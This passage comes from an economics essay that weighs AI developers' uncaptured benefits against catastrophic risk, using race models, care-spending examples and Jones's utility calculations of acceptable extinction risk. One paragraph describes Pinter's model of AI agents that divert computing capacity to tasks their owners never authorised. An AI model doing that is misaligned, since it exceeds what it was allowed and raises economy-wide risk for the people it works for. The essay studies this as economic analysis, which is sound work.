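This limit is evidently loose, since many customers paid about 22 times as much for Claude. But the authors argue that developers have to spend whatever they earn on staying ahead, because the cost of training a leading model has risen about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They compare developers with EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. Its chief engineer won a Nobel Prize in 1979, but EMI had put all its scanner revenue into keeping its lead and needed a rescue by 1980.

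Chip suppliers are in a much stronger position. Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, dominate the supply of memory. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite estimates that AI chips used 9% of the output of one of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2025 and would use 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027. Nvidia and TSMC even ration their orders instead of raising prices until demand falls, so they could be charging more than they do. Investors had noticed this strength by August 2025, when Nvidia was worth about $4.5 trillion and OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic together less than $1 trillion, according to Smith (2025), in *Who will actually profit from the AI boom?*

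Suppliers' profits complicate the idea of a positive spillover. Suppose an AI system creates $100 of benefit, of which customers keep $60, chip companies $30 and the developer $10. The developer fails to capture $90, but a third of that goes to the chip companies, which profit whenever anyone builds more AI. They can invest in developers or lend to them, which partly makes up for the developers' weak incentive to build AI.

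Some of the suppliers' profits aren't a benefit to society. The Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that prices have climbed for memory chips and other things data centres need. The New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics (2026) reported that these costs are now making consumer electronics more expensive. If data centres bid up the price of memory and a laptop costs $50 more as a result, its buyer loses what the memory company gains. Adding the company's profit to B without subtracting the buyer's loss would be the same mistake as counting a client's savings but not the translator's loss (section 2).

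### Could developers come to capture more?

Garicano and Saa-Requejo describe how their prediction could fail. Google beat Microsoft in web search because more searches improved its results, which attracted more searches. An AI developer might gain a similar advantage, most plausibly in programming. In the extreme case, its models would improve themselves, and rivals might never catch up. Customers would have no comparable model to switch to, and cheap downloadable models would no longer hold prices down.

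The authors doubt that this will happen in most industries. The data that could improve a model for a particular business usually stays on that business's computers, and contracts often forbid the developer to train on it. A second reason is that Google had far more searches to learn from than Microsoft did, whereas the leading AI models are only slightly ahead of the downloadable ones.

The scale of investment suggests that many investors are more optimistic. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* gives a projection of $10.3 trillion in spending on data centres and their equipment from 2025 to 2032. Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* reports that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and were expected to spend about twice as much in 2026. It argues that these companies risk bankruptcy unless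 their expected profits grow to match.

But investors may be wrong about how much of the value companies will keep. Between 1995 and 2000, the market value of American computer, software and communications companies rose by nearly $6 trillion. Nordhaus calculated that rapid innovation could justify such a rise only if these companies kept at least half of the benefit they created. If they kept 7%, innovation would justify a rise of about $410 billion. At the peak of the boom in 2000, the industry as a whole was losing money.

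The cancellation argument would be weaker if one AI developer pulled far ahead and captured a larger share of B. If B is $1 trillion, a developer that captures 10% leaves $900 billion to others, while one that captures 60% leaves $400 billion. A dominant developer would probably also charge prices that keep some people from using its system, as the inventor did in Arrow's example, so B would be smaller than it could be. The case for leaving a developer alone because it is paid too little is therefore weakest for a company with a commanding lead, which may well be the one with the most dangerous systems.

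### Productivity

If AI were already creating enormous benefits for businesses, the economy should be producing noticeably more with the same workers and equipment. So far there is little evidence of this. Furman (2026), a former chief economic adviser to President Obama, wrote in November in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* that signs of higher productivity from AI are "debatable and not large".

He used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate that the boom in building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the rise in share prices that came with it. The effect is small because about three quarters of the extra spending goes on imports. The 0.6% doesn't measure what AI is worth. It comes from spending on construction, equipment and consumption and leaves out any gain in productivity, so building a data centre would add to it even if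 nobody ever used the data centre.

Carollo and colleagues also found only small effects on productivity. They attribute the recent pickup in productivity mainly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI, and note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

*One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, February 2026) reports a more optimistic view, that businesses are now reaching the rising part of a "J-curve". According to this theory, a company that adopts a major new technology first has to retrain its staff and reorganise their work, which costs money and produces nothing that statistics record, so productivity stalls or falls before it rises.

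Furman accepts part of this. In an interview for *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), published in July by the Chinese business newspaper Yicai (冯, 2026), he estimated that perhaps 10% of companies had worked out how to get large gains from AI. Most had not adopted it on any scale, and some had become less productive because they had hired people to experiment with it. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, was more sceptical, calculating that the combined productivity of American labour and capital had fallen in 2026.

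Furman's best guess was that AI had added a total of about half a percentage point to American productivity since 2019. In an economy of roughly $34 trillion, that is worth about $170 billion a year, close to the estimated surplus of chatbot users. The two figures can't just be added together, because nearly half of the people in the March survey used AI at work and probably had this in mind when they valued it. Neither figure includes benefits to people in other countries or the future uses of discoveries made with AI.

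He expected productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% to 2.5% a year, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Sums large enough to justify a serious risk of catastrophe would have to come mostly from future growth of this kind, which section 5 discusses.

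## When the two externalities cancel and when they do not

The effect of AI's uncaptured benefit, however large, depends on which decision the developer is making. A large benefit to others can offset a risk to others when a developer decides whether to build a system, and sometimes when it decides how soon to release one. But when the developer decides how much to spend on safety, the same benefit usually makes its choice worse. The dollar figures and probabilities in the worked examples below are illustrations, not estimates.

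### Whether to build

As section 1 showed, a developer that thinks only of profit makes the right decision about whether to build when the following is zero:

Net external effect = (1 − s)B − (1 − q)pD

Suppose a system would create $10 trillion of benefit, of which the developer captures 5%. A catastrophe would kill all eight billion people. If each life counts for $1 million, a tenth of the American figure because most people live in poorer countries, the loss is $8,000 trillion. The developer bears almost none of it, so q is close to zero. The two externalities cancel when:

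0.95 × $10 trillion = p × $8,000 trillion, so p ≈ 0.12%

Below the break-even risk, the project does other people more good than harm in expectation. If the benefit is $1,000 trillion, the break-even risk rises to about 12%, or about 11% if a catastrophe would also eliminate the benefit.

Netting the benefit against the risk is right for this decision, because nobody can have one without the other. But nothing moves the actual risk towards the break-even level. If the system costs $100 billion to build, the developer makes $400 billion whether the risk is 0.01% or 1%, so it builds the system either way. Society gains about $9 trillion if the risk is 0.01% and loses about $70 trillion if it is 1%.

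### How much to spend on safety

In practice, developers can lower the risk, which we have treated as fixed so far. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) uses a distinction from the economics of accidents between how much people do an activity and how carefully they do it. Drivers, for example, choose both how many miles to drive and how cautiously to drive them. The benefits of a trip may justify making it without justifying driving drunk.

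Suppose the risk is 10% if the developer takes no care, and that spending x on care reduces it to:

p = 10% × exp(−x ÷ $10 billion)

Each additional $10 billion then removes about 63% of whatever risk remains. Suppose also that a catastrophe would destroy the system's benefit, including the developer's revenue. Whoever chooses the level of care has a stake, the total that they would lose in a catastrophe. One more dollar of care lowers the risk by p ÷ $10 billion, so it is worth spending as long as p × stake is more than $10 billion. The chooser therefore stops at:

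Chosen risk = $10 billion ÷ stake

The developer's stake is sB + qD, which is $500 billion if it captures 5% of the benefit and bears none of the other losses. Society's stake is B + D, or $8,010 trillion.

| Who chooses | Stake | Spending on care | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer capturing 2% | $200 billion | $7 billion | 5% |
| Developer capturing 5% | $500 billion | $16 billion | 2% |
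| Developer capturing 20% | $2 trillion | $30 billion | 0.5% |
| Society | $8,010 trillion | $113 billion | 0.0001% |

If a developer that captures 5% of the benefits chooses how much to spend on care, the project costs society about $150 trillion in expectation. At the level of care society would choose, the project is worth almost $9.9 trillion, before the cost of building the system. That level requires about $97 billion more in spending, which is small compared with either figure.

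The table also shows that a developer takes less care when it captures less of the benefit. At 1%, it would spend nothing at all. The benefit to others, which the cancellation argument counts in the developer's favour, is here one more thing that the developer gambles with and doesn't own. Subtracting the developer's stake from society's gives:

Difference in stakes = (1 − s)B + (1 − q)D

In the formula for the net external effect, the two terms have opposite signs. In this one they add up.

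The two externalities can cancel exactly even when the developer is far too careless. In the example, this happens when the benefit is about $41 trillion. A developer capturing 5% of it spends $30 billion on care and leaves a risk of 0.49%. Other people's expected gain and expected loss are then both about $39 trillion, so premise 5 of the cancellation argument holds. But spending another $83 billion on care would remove nearly all of that expected loss.

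This all assumes that spending money makes the system safer. Nobody knows whether it does so at anything like this rate, and if it had no effect, the only decision left would be whether to build. It also assumes that precautions cost money but leave the system as useful as before. Some precautions instead remove part of the benefit, for instance by blocking questions about biology that are usually innocent. Suppose a restriction would remove 1% of the system's benefit. The developer would give up 1% of its revenue to protect the rest, so it would accept the restriction only if the probability of catastrophe fell by at least one percentage point. Society would accept it for a fall of about 0.001 percentage points. The developer's threshold is the same whatever share of the benefit it captures, so spillovers neither worsen nor offset this kind of carelessness.

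Formal work on ordinary AI errors supports the view that developers take less care when they capture less of the value they create. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a provider that sells access to its AI model to competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. A safer model saves these firms money, but the provider bargains with each firm over its fee and gets only part of the saving, so it may invest less in safety than would be best for the industry or for society. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, which fall mostly on bystanders rather than paying customers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have even less reason to prevent harms that are spread over many people, appear late or are hard to trace.

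### Developers would die too

The best objection to this example is Barnett's point from section 1 that extinction would kill the developers too, so q can't be close to zero. The example can allow for a larger q.

Suppose the company has 5,000 employees and values each of their lives at $10 million. This adds $50 billion to its stake, and the risk it chooses falls from 2% to 1.8%. If it also counts four family members for each employee, the risk falls to 1.3%. Rich people may put a much higher price on their own safety. At $1 billion per employee, without counting families, the company would spend $40 billion on care and accept a risk of 0.18%, which is still about 1,500 times what society would choose. To close the gap, it would have to value each employee's life at about $1.6 trillion.

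Prices for small risks may not apply here, since someone might refuse a 2% chance of dying no matter how much they were offered. But even if the company's leaders refuse any risk above 0.1%, the expected loss to society is still about $8 trillion, most of the $10 trillion the system is worth.

Concern for strangers reduces the risk more than fear for oneself, because there are so many strangers. A developer that gave the loss to everyone else 1% of its full weight would lower the risk to about 0.012%, which is still 100 times the level society would choose.

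Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, describes a case with a much stricter limit. Physicists on the Manhattan Project feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would not go ahead if the chance was more than about three in a million, and calculations put it slightly lower. Polborn calls such precision a fantasy, because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. Even people who sincerely want to live can misjudge the danger in this way. An early hydrogen bomb later released two and a half times the energy its designers had calculated.

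Rivals weaken a developer's motive to avoid a catastrophe that would kill it too. In Polborn's model, several developers choose how tightly to restrict a new technology, and the loosest restrictions any of them chooses determine the chance of a catastrophe that kills them all. Looser restrictions also make a developer's product stronger and so more likely to win a prize. Suppose two developers each value winning at a tenth of what they value survival, and neither takes any risk at first. If loosening its restrictions would raise one developer's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, it would accept a risk of up to about 0.9% that everyone dies. If loosening would make it certain to win, it would accept up to about 4.5%. The other developer reasons the same way, so both loosen their restrictions, and each still has a 50% chance of winning but now faces the added risk.

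If a small advantage is decisive enough, every developer drops all restrictions, however little it values winning. A lone developer would get the prize anyway, so it has no reason to take the risk. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the loss from a catastrophe enters every competitor's calculation in the same way. It therefore drops out of the decision about when to deploy, and making the catastrophe worse does not delay deployment.

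These results depend on the models' assumptions about the danger. If a developer can make the world safer by holding back, because its rivals are well behind or would follow its example, self-preservation becomes a stronger reason to do so.

### How fast to go

Pace is the one decision on which the developer can err in either direction, by building too fast or too slowly. If a single developer captures 5% of the benefit from the earlier $10 trillion system, waiting a year to build it costs society $500 billion at a 5% discount rate but costs the developer only $25 billion. If computing power becomes cheaper in the meantime and the delay saves $50 billion in building costs, the developer will wait. If the system is safe, society ends up $450 billion worse off.

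The conclusion changes if researchers use the year to make the system safer. Waiting is then good for society if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than about one in 18,000. But if waiting saved no money, the same developer would build immediately unless it lowered that probability by at least five percentage points. A lone developer may therefore wait too long to build a safe system and not long enough to build a dangerous one.

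If the developer has a rival, and a year's delay gives that rival an even chance of taking the whole market, the delay costs the developer around $250 billion in expected revenue. Saving $50 billion on construction is then no longer reason enough to wait. For a safe system, this is an improvement, because business stealing, which section 2 described as a reason for wasteful spending, here corrects the developer's tendency to wait too long. The two distortions act on the same decision in opposite directions, so it makes sense to net them. But the developer's pace depends on how close its rivals are, while the best pace for society depends on how much safer a delay would make the system, so the two would match only by luck.

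Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how strong the pressure from rivals might be. Three developers each choose how much of their computing power to devote to more capable AI, during the period between AI that automates programming and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. A catastrophe at any of the three would destroy the value of all of them. If there is none, whoever arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize. Gan works out how much safety an extra month must buy before a developer will accept the delay, expressed as a reduction in the cumulative hazard (which is close to the probability of catastrophe when that is small):

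Required reduction = 0.25% (ordinary impatience) + 0.50% (risk borne by the other two) + 7.5% (fear of losing the prize) ≈ 8.3%

If the three followed a common rule that served their joint interest, 0.25% would be enough. Under that rule, the period would last 69 months with a 6% chance of catastrophe, compared with 18 months and 75% in the race. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that the developers would race at that speed. The model therefore shows what would have to be true for such a race to occur, but isn't evidence that one is occurring. If the chance of catastrophe in the race is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%.

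Gan leaves out both externalities, the gains to consumers and the losses to people outside the industry, but a rough calculation can include them. If a catastrophe would destroy the consumers' gains and a delay would only postpone them, including these gains raises the cost of waiting and the value of safety in the same proportion. The risk reduction required by the common rule therefore stays at 0.25%. Including eight billion lives raises only the value of safety. With the benefit at $10 trillion and the loss at $8,000 trillion, the required reduction falls to 0.25% ÷ 801, or about 0.0003%. On these assumptions, the lives at stake are a strong reason to go slower than the common rule, and uncaptured benefits are no reason to go faster. The benefits would count for more if people died during the delay because AI had not yet found the treatments they needed.

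In Gan's model, knowledge spillovers can slow developers down. If all developers published every advance immediately, none could get ahead of the others, and each would raise the danger to itself as well as to everyone else, so they would slow down to the common pace. This seems to contradict Weil's worry, mentioned in section 2, that publishing details of a leading model pushes the leaders to move faster. But Gan assumes that publication is immediate and complete. In reality, releases come late and leave some research secret, so a lead is still worth having, and foreign rivals can also read what is published.

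Rival firms may slow down together instead of racing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that watch each other's progress while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk losing all future profits. If this risk is low, both race. If it is high enough, slowing down together is stable and racing is not, at least among the strategies the paper focuses on. At intermediate levels either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. The firms in this model care only about profit, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if they also counted losses to society. Restraint is harder when firms can hide what their newest systems can do.

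In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that a firm that stops can't start again. Under that assumption, two competitors never stop sooner than a monopolist would. If they see each other's decisions immediately, they eventually stop, provided the risk grows large enough compared with the profit from continuing. If they learn of those decisions too slowly, both may continue until disaster strikes. The monopolist may itself stop too early or too late for society, depending on the benefits and losses that fall on others.

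### Speed, safety and the number of firms

Speed and safety also compete for the same money and computing power. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Resources put into speed make the firm more likely to build AGI first, while those put into safety make its AGI less likely to lead to doom.

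If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical market size, firms race even though each would expect to lose by achieving AGI. In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that they don't withdraw because a catastrophe caused by another firm would hit them anyway, so they may as well try to win.

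Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on how many firms are competing. Extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because they spend enough of the resources on safety, but make it more dangerous when there are many. The same tax or subsidy on computing power could therefore raise or lower the risk, and a government could not predict which from the size of the uncaptured benefit.

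The models differ on the effect of additional competitors. In Polborn's earlier model, two rivals are the worst case, because with more rivals a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins. In the later model, more firms make the outcome worse because they divide a fixed pool of resources. In Gan's model, each developer has its own computing power, so a new entrant adds to the total. Overall risk rises with the number of developers in Gan's calibrated cases, though under one assumption about the hazard, each developer may slow down.

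Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also differ from Gan on whether one firm can lead by example. They find that if a firm can credibly commit to going more slowly and safely, its rivals should slow down too, which can leave them all better off. In Gan's main example, if one of three developers slows to the common pace, the other two only reduce the share of their computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 35%. This achieves 27% of the risk reduction that a rule binding all three would bring.

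### Why one correction is not enough

In the 1950s, the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen formulated the rule that a government generally needs at least as many independent policy instruments as it has targets. This rule explains why netting the two externalities works for some decisions and fails for others. A single tax or subsidy equal to the net externality can steer one quantity, but if a government wants developers to build worthwhile systems, make them safe and release them at the right time, that one instrument can't do all three.

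Suppose regulators in Gan's model made all three developers raise the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5% to 25%, without limiting how fast they develop more capable AI. The developers would respond by racing harder, using the remaining 75% for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%. With the same share devoted to safety and a common rule on pace, it would be about 4%. Gan makes this point about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

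Correcting just one of the two externalities can still do harm, and this is the best argument for netting. Suppose that no amount of care could bring the risk from the $10 trillion system below 0.01%. The expected loss of life at that risk is worth $800 billion. If a government charged the developer that amount, the developer would abandon the project, since it expects to earn only $500 billion. Society would lose a system worth about $9 trillion after subtracting the expected loss of life.

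The theory of the second best generalises this. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster formalised it in 1956 to work out what happens when an economy can't meet all the conditions for the best outcome (Suranovic, *The Theory of the Second-Best*). Removing one distortion while another remains may then make people worse off. In *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, Lipsey (2012) says the effect of any one policy change depends on the context in which a government makes it. He disputes the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's argument that governments should usually correct each distortion separately when they can't work out the ideal combination. On Ng's view, governments should charge for catastrophic risk even if they can't pay developers for their spillovers, while on Lipsey's they need to look at the particular case first.

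*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models AI agents that divert computing capacity from useful work to tasks their owners never authorised, which raises the risk of a loss to the whole economy. With a single industry, firms may invest too much in AI, in line with the standard argument about risk. With two industries, such as software and consumer devices, more AI in one can make the other's product scarcer and more valuable, which encourages the other industry's agents to do useful work. In the paper's computed example, a small charge on AI capacity in one industry leaves people better off, but a charge in the other leaves them worse off.

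James Buchanan described the classic case in 1969. Suppose a monopolist charges $80 for a product that costs $50 to make and causes $20 of pollution per unit. The next customer would pay just under $80 for a unit that costs society $70, including the pollution, so the monopolist already produces too little. A $20 tax on each unit would make it produce even less. Netting gives the right answer about output here because market power and pollution distort the same decision in opposite directions. By contrast, the hour of an AI agent's work in section 2 sold at cost, so no markup was reducing sales and nothing offset the harm to bystanders.

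But suppose the monopolist could fit a filter that prevents all the pollution for $5 per unit. If the government leaves the monopolist alone because it already produces too little, the monopolist has no reason to fit the filter, and society forgoes $15 on every unit. A tax on each unit sold wouldn't help, because the monopolist would owe it with or without the filter. Plott argues in *Externalities and Corrective Taxes* that economists following Pigou often made this mistake, proposing to tax a factory's product when they should usually have proposed taxing its smoke. A charge on the pollution itself would lead the monopolist to fit the filter, and the government could then deal with the low output separately.

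The same solution works for the abandoned AI system. The government could charge the developer $800 billion for the risk and also pay it a fixed $500 billion for building the system. The developer would come out $100 billion ahead after paying construction costs of $100 billion, so it would build. It would also have every reason to reduce the risk if it found a way, because the charge would fall and the payment would not. Adding the two sums together in the developer's accounts does no harm, as long as the charge still depends on how dangerous the system is. A government that netted the externalities in advance and then did nothing would lose that incentive. (Section 8 considers whether anyone could measure the risk well enough to set such a charge.)

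Charging for risk also does not always make a subsidy necessary. In the earlier example, where spending could reduce the risk, a developer charged for the whole expected loss would spend about $113 billion on care and pay about $10 billion for the remaining risk. It would keep $377 billion of its $500 billion in revenue, enough to cover the cost of building many systems. The charge is most likely to deter a good project when there is a substantial remaining risk that nobody knows how to reduce.

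### Which technologies to speed up

Some technologies mainly protect people and others mainly add to the danger, so a government can also ask which kinds of research deserve support. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers from other technologies. For AI, protective technologies include methods for detecting deception by AI systems, vaccines against engineered diseases, and the proofs of software security described in section 2.

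Adam Jaffe, Richard Newell and Robert Stavins argued in 2005 that two market failures reinforce each other in clean technology. Companies invent too little of it because other firms copy their ideas, and adopt too little of it because polluting costs them nothing. A pollution tax creates demand for clean technology but doesn't pay inventors for ideas that others copy. A research subsidy does pay inventors, but it gives polluters little reason to buy what they invent. Jaffe and his colleagues therefore favoured using both kinds of policy.

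Research on AI safety is in much the same position, because its results spread to rivals and it lowers a risk that falls mostly on other people. Trout notes that safety research also has large upfront costs. Subsidising all AI research would fund safety work, but it would also fund capability research, whose spillovers can add to the danger. The negative tax on computing power that Albrecht considered would have the same problem.

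In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) estimates the effects of such a shift, using the same scenario as the model of the race. A single developer begins by using 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Moving some of the customers' share to safety, especially early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the milder version. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during this period, but advances in capability are not delayed. On these figures, society could have considerably more safety and still keep most of the benefit to others.

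Taking the computing power from capability research instead slows the arrival of better models, but it gives safety researchers more time before each advance. Which source loses less value depends on whether the developer can switch its research computers to serving customers when the period ends. If it can, delay loses a lot of value, and the extra computing power should come from what currently serves customers. If it can't, some should come from capability research too.

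Pinter finds a similar advantage in redirecting spending. If every firm spends more on checking what its AI agents do and nothing else changes, people aren't necessarily better off, because wages rise and the agents have less reason to do useful work. But a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to checking can make people better off, because it reduces both the misuse of computing power and the risk to the economy without reducing useful production.

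Safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research. Work on making models follow instructions reliably, for example, lowers some risks and also makes the models easier to sell. Gan finds that committing to a fixed division of computing power has little downside when safety research doesn't also advance capability. When it does, a regulator that doesn't yet know the size of this effect can't tell in advance which divisions have an acceptable downside.

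## How much catastrophic risk the benefits could justify

Imagine a planner who decides whether to build an advanced AI system and counts every benefit and every loss, no matter who receives it. The shares s and q don't matter to this planner. The system is worth building if B is larger than pD plus the cost of building it. The highest p that the planner would accept therefore tests premise 5 of the cancellation argument, that the two externalities sum to zero or more. (Premise 5 leaves out the developer's own gain and loss, but these are small if s and q are small.)

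Section 4 calculated a break-even risk from sums of money. That method can mislead when the benefits are enormous, because an extra dollar does less for people who are already rich.

### Why extra consumption buys less and less

Someone living on $10,000 a year gains much more from an extra $1,000 than someone living on $1 million does. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, where utility measures how well off a person is. The curvature of utility, γ (gamma), measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises. Each time consumption doubles, that value falls to half its previous level if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2 and an eighth if γ is 3.

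If γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so growth can add utility without limit. If γ is above 1, utility approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. For example, if γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much utility as the one before.

To weigh consumption against the risk of death, the planner also needs to know what being alive is worth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, takes this from American figures. (This is Charles Jones, not the Jones of Jones and Summers, and a journal version of his paper followed in 2024.) A life worth $10 million with 40 years left comes to $250,000 a year, about six times what the average American consumes. If today's consumption is 1 and being dead has a utility of zero, then for γ = 2:

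Utility per year = 7 − 1 ÷ consumption

The average American's utility is 6 today, and it would be 6.5 if consumption doubled and 6.9 if it rose tenfold. It cannot exceed 7, so the average American already has six-sevenths of the utility that consumption could provide. With a logarithmic utility function, utility would instead rise from 6 to 10 if people became 55 times richer, and it would keep rising as they grew richer still.

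### Faster growth against extinction

Jones first imagines an AI technology that makes consumption grow by 10% a year for as long as people use it, but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He made up the 1% for illustration. Using the technology for another year is worthwhile as long as:

1% × value of a year of life ≤ 10%

Here a year of life is initially worth 6 times annual consumption. That multiple grows as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less and less to them while staying alive matters just as much. Once the multiple reaches 10, they should stop accepting the risk from AI.

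With logarithmic utility, this takes 40 years. By then people are 55 times richer if they have survived, but they have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the danger is 2% a year instead of 1%, they should never start, since 2% × 6 is 12%, which is more than 10%.

Jones then considers a gamble that happens only once. If it succeeds, consumption grows by 10% a year forever instead of 2%. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. The planner is indifferent when the value of the future with AI, multiplied by the chance of surviving, equals the value of the future without AI. This gives:

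Highest acceptable risk = 1 − (value of future without AI ÷ value of future with AI)

For γ = 2, adding up utility over all future years gives:

Value of future = 7 ÷ r − 1 ÷ (r + g)

The growth rate is g, and r is the rate at which later years count for less. Jones sets r at 2%, half of it for impatience (after allowing for births) and half for the 1% of people who die each year. The first term is what the future would be worth if utility were always at its ceiling, and the second is the shortfall, which shrinks faster when growth is faster. So:

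Without AI: 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ 0.04 = 325

With AI: 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ 0.12 ≈ 341.7

Highest acceptable risk = 1 − 325 ÷ 341.7 ≈ 4.9%

Even if AI made everyone infinitely rich overnight, the value of the future would rise only to 350, and the highest acceptable risk to 7.1%. This is because people already have six-sevenths of the maximum possible utility, and ordinary growth would close half of the remaining gap without AI. With logarithmic utility, which has no maximum, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers values of γ above 1, but disliking a conclusion isn't evidence about how people value consumption.

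The ceiling limits how large B can be in the break-even calculation of section 4. A highest acceptable risk of 7.1% means B is about 8% of D. If D is $8,000 trillion, unlimited wealth is worth about $620 trillion. One example in section 4 used a benefit of $1,000 trillion, which on these assumptions couldn't come from higher consumption alone.

Jones points out that poorer people have more to gain and so would accept more risk. If we apply his formula to someone who consumes half as much as the average American, the highest risk they would accept in exchange for infinite consumption rises from 7% to 14%, and for someone who consumes a quarter as much, it rises to 29%. Most people are poorer than Americans, so a planner who counted everyone would accept more risk than the American figures suggest, as long as AI made poor people rich too.

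### Longer lives

An AI system that could speed up growth this much might also cure cancer and heart disease. Suppose it halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. In the formula, r falls from 2% to 1.5%:

With AI and longer lives: 7 ÷ 0.015 − 1 ÷ 0.115 ≈ 458

Highest acceptable risk = 1 − 325 ÷ 458 ≈ 29%

Longer lives matter so much more than wealth because a second century of life can be as good as the first, whereas more money adds little for people who are already rich. The table gives the highest one-time risk of extinction that Jones's planner would accept.

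| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The figures for longer lives are probably too high, because Jones assumes that without AI the death rate would stay at 1% forever. If ordinary medicine would lower it to 0.75% anyway, the 29% falls to about 18%. He also compares using AI now with never using it, though he notes that waiting until the technology is safer may be better (discussed in section 6).

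The formula also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces a 10% risk either way. Many people think extinction is worse, and Jones accepts that this could justify more caution.

### How much to spend on lowering the risk

So far the planner could only accept or refuse the risk. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, supposes that AI is coming anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He begins with Covid-19, when Americans faced a mortality risk of roughly 0.3% and gave up about 4% of GDP, mainly by cutting back on economic activity. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large.

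Jones also works from the value of a statistical life, since he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount for Covid. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000). Spread over 10 to 20 years, that sum could justify spending 5–10% of income each year.

This would be the value of removing the whole risk, but money may remove only part of it. In the baseline version of Jones's model, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in ten years' time. Safety spending could eliminate at most half of this risk, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. He calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year until then.

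Since nobody knows the right numbers, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen ones. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of that risk that spending could eliminate from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million.

| | Baseline simulations | Modest altruism | Higher possible risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average best share of GDP | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
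| Runs where the best share is at least 1% | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |
| Runs where the best share is zero | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |

The baseline counts only people alive today. "Modest altruism" adds one future person for each of them, which triples the value of avoiding extinction. In the last column, the risk can be as high as 10%.

The best share is zero when the risk is tiny or when money does little to reduce it. Jones's condition for spending nothing is approximately:

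Effect of one year's GDP × years until the risk arrives × value of removing the risk < 1

The effect is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, and the value of removing that risk is measured in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the result would be 0.3 and the best share to spend would be zero.

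These results, from a January 2025 draft, seem to overstate the case for spending. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, this is worth $25,000 per person but costs $85,000. Even the first dollar, which does the most good, buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. Jones's condition appears to count the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. The simulations use the same formula, so their average shares are probably too high, and the best share should be zero in more of them.

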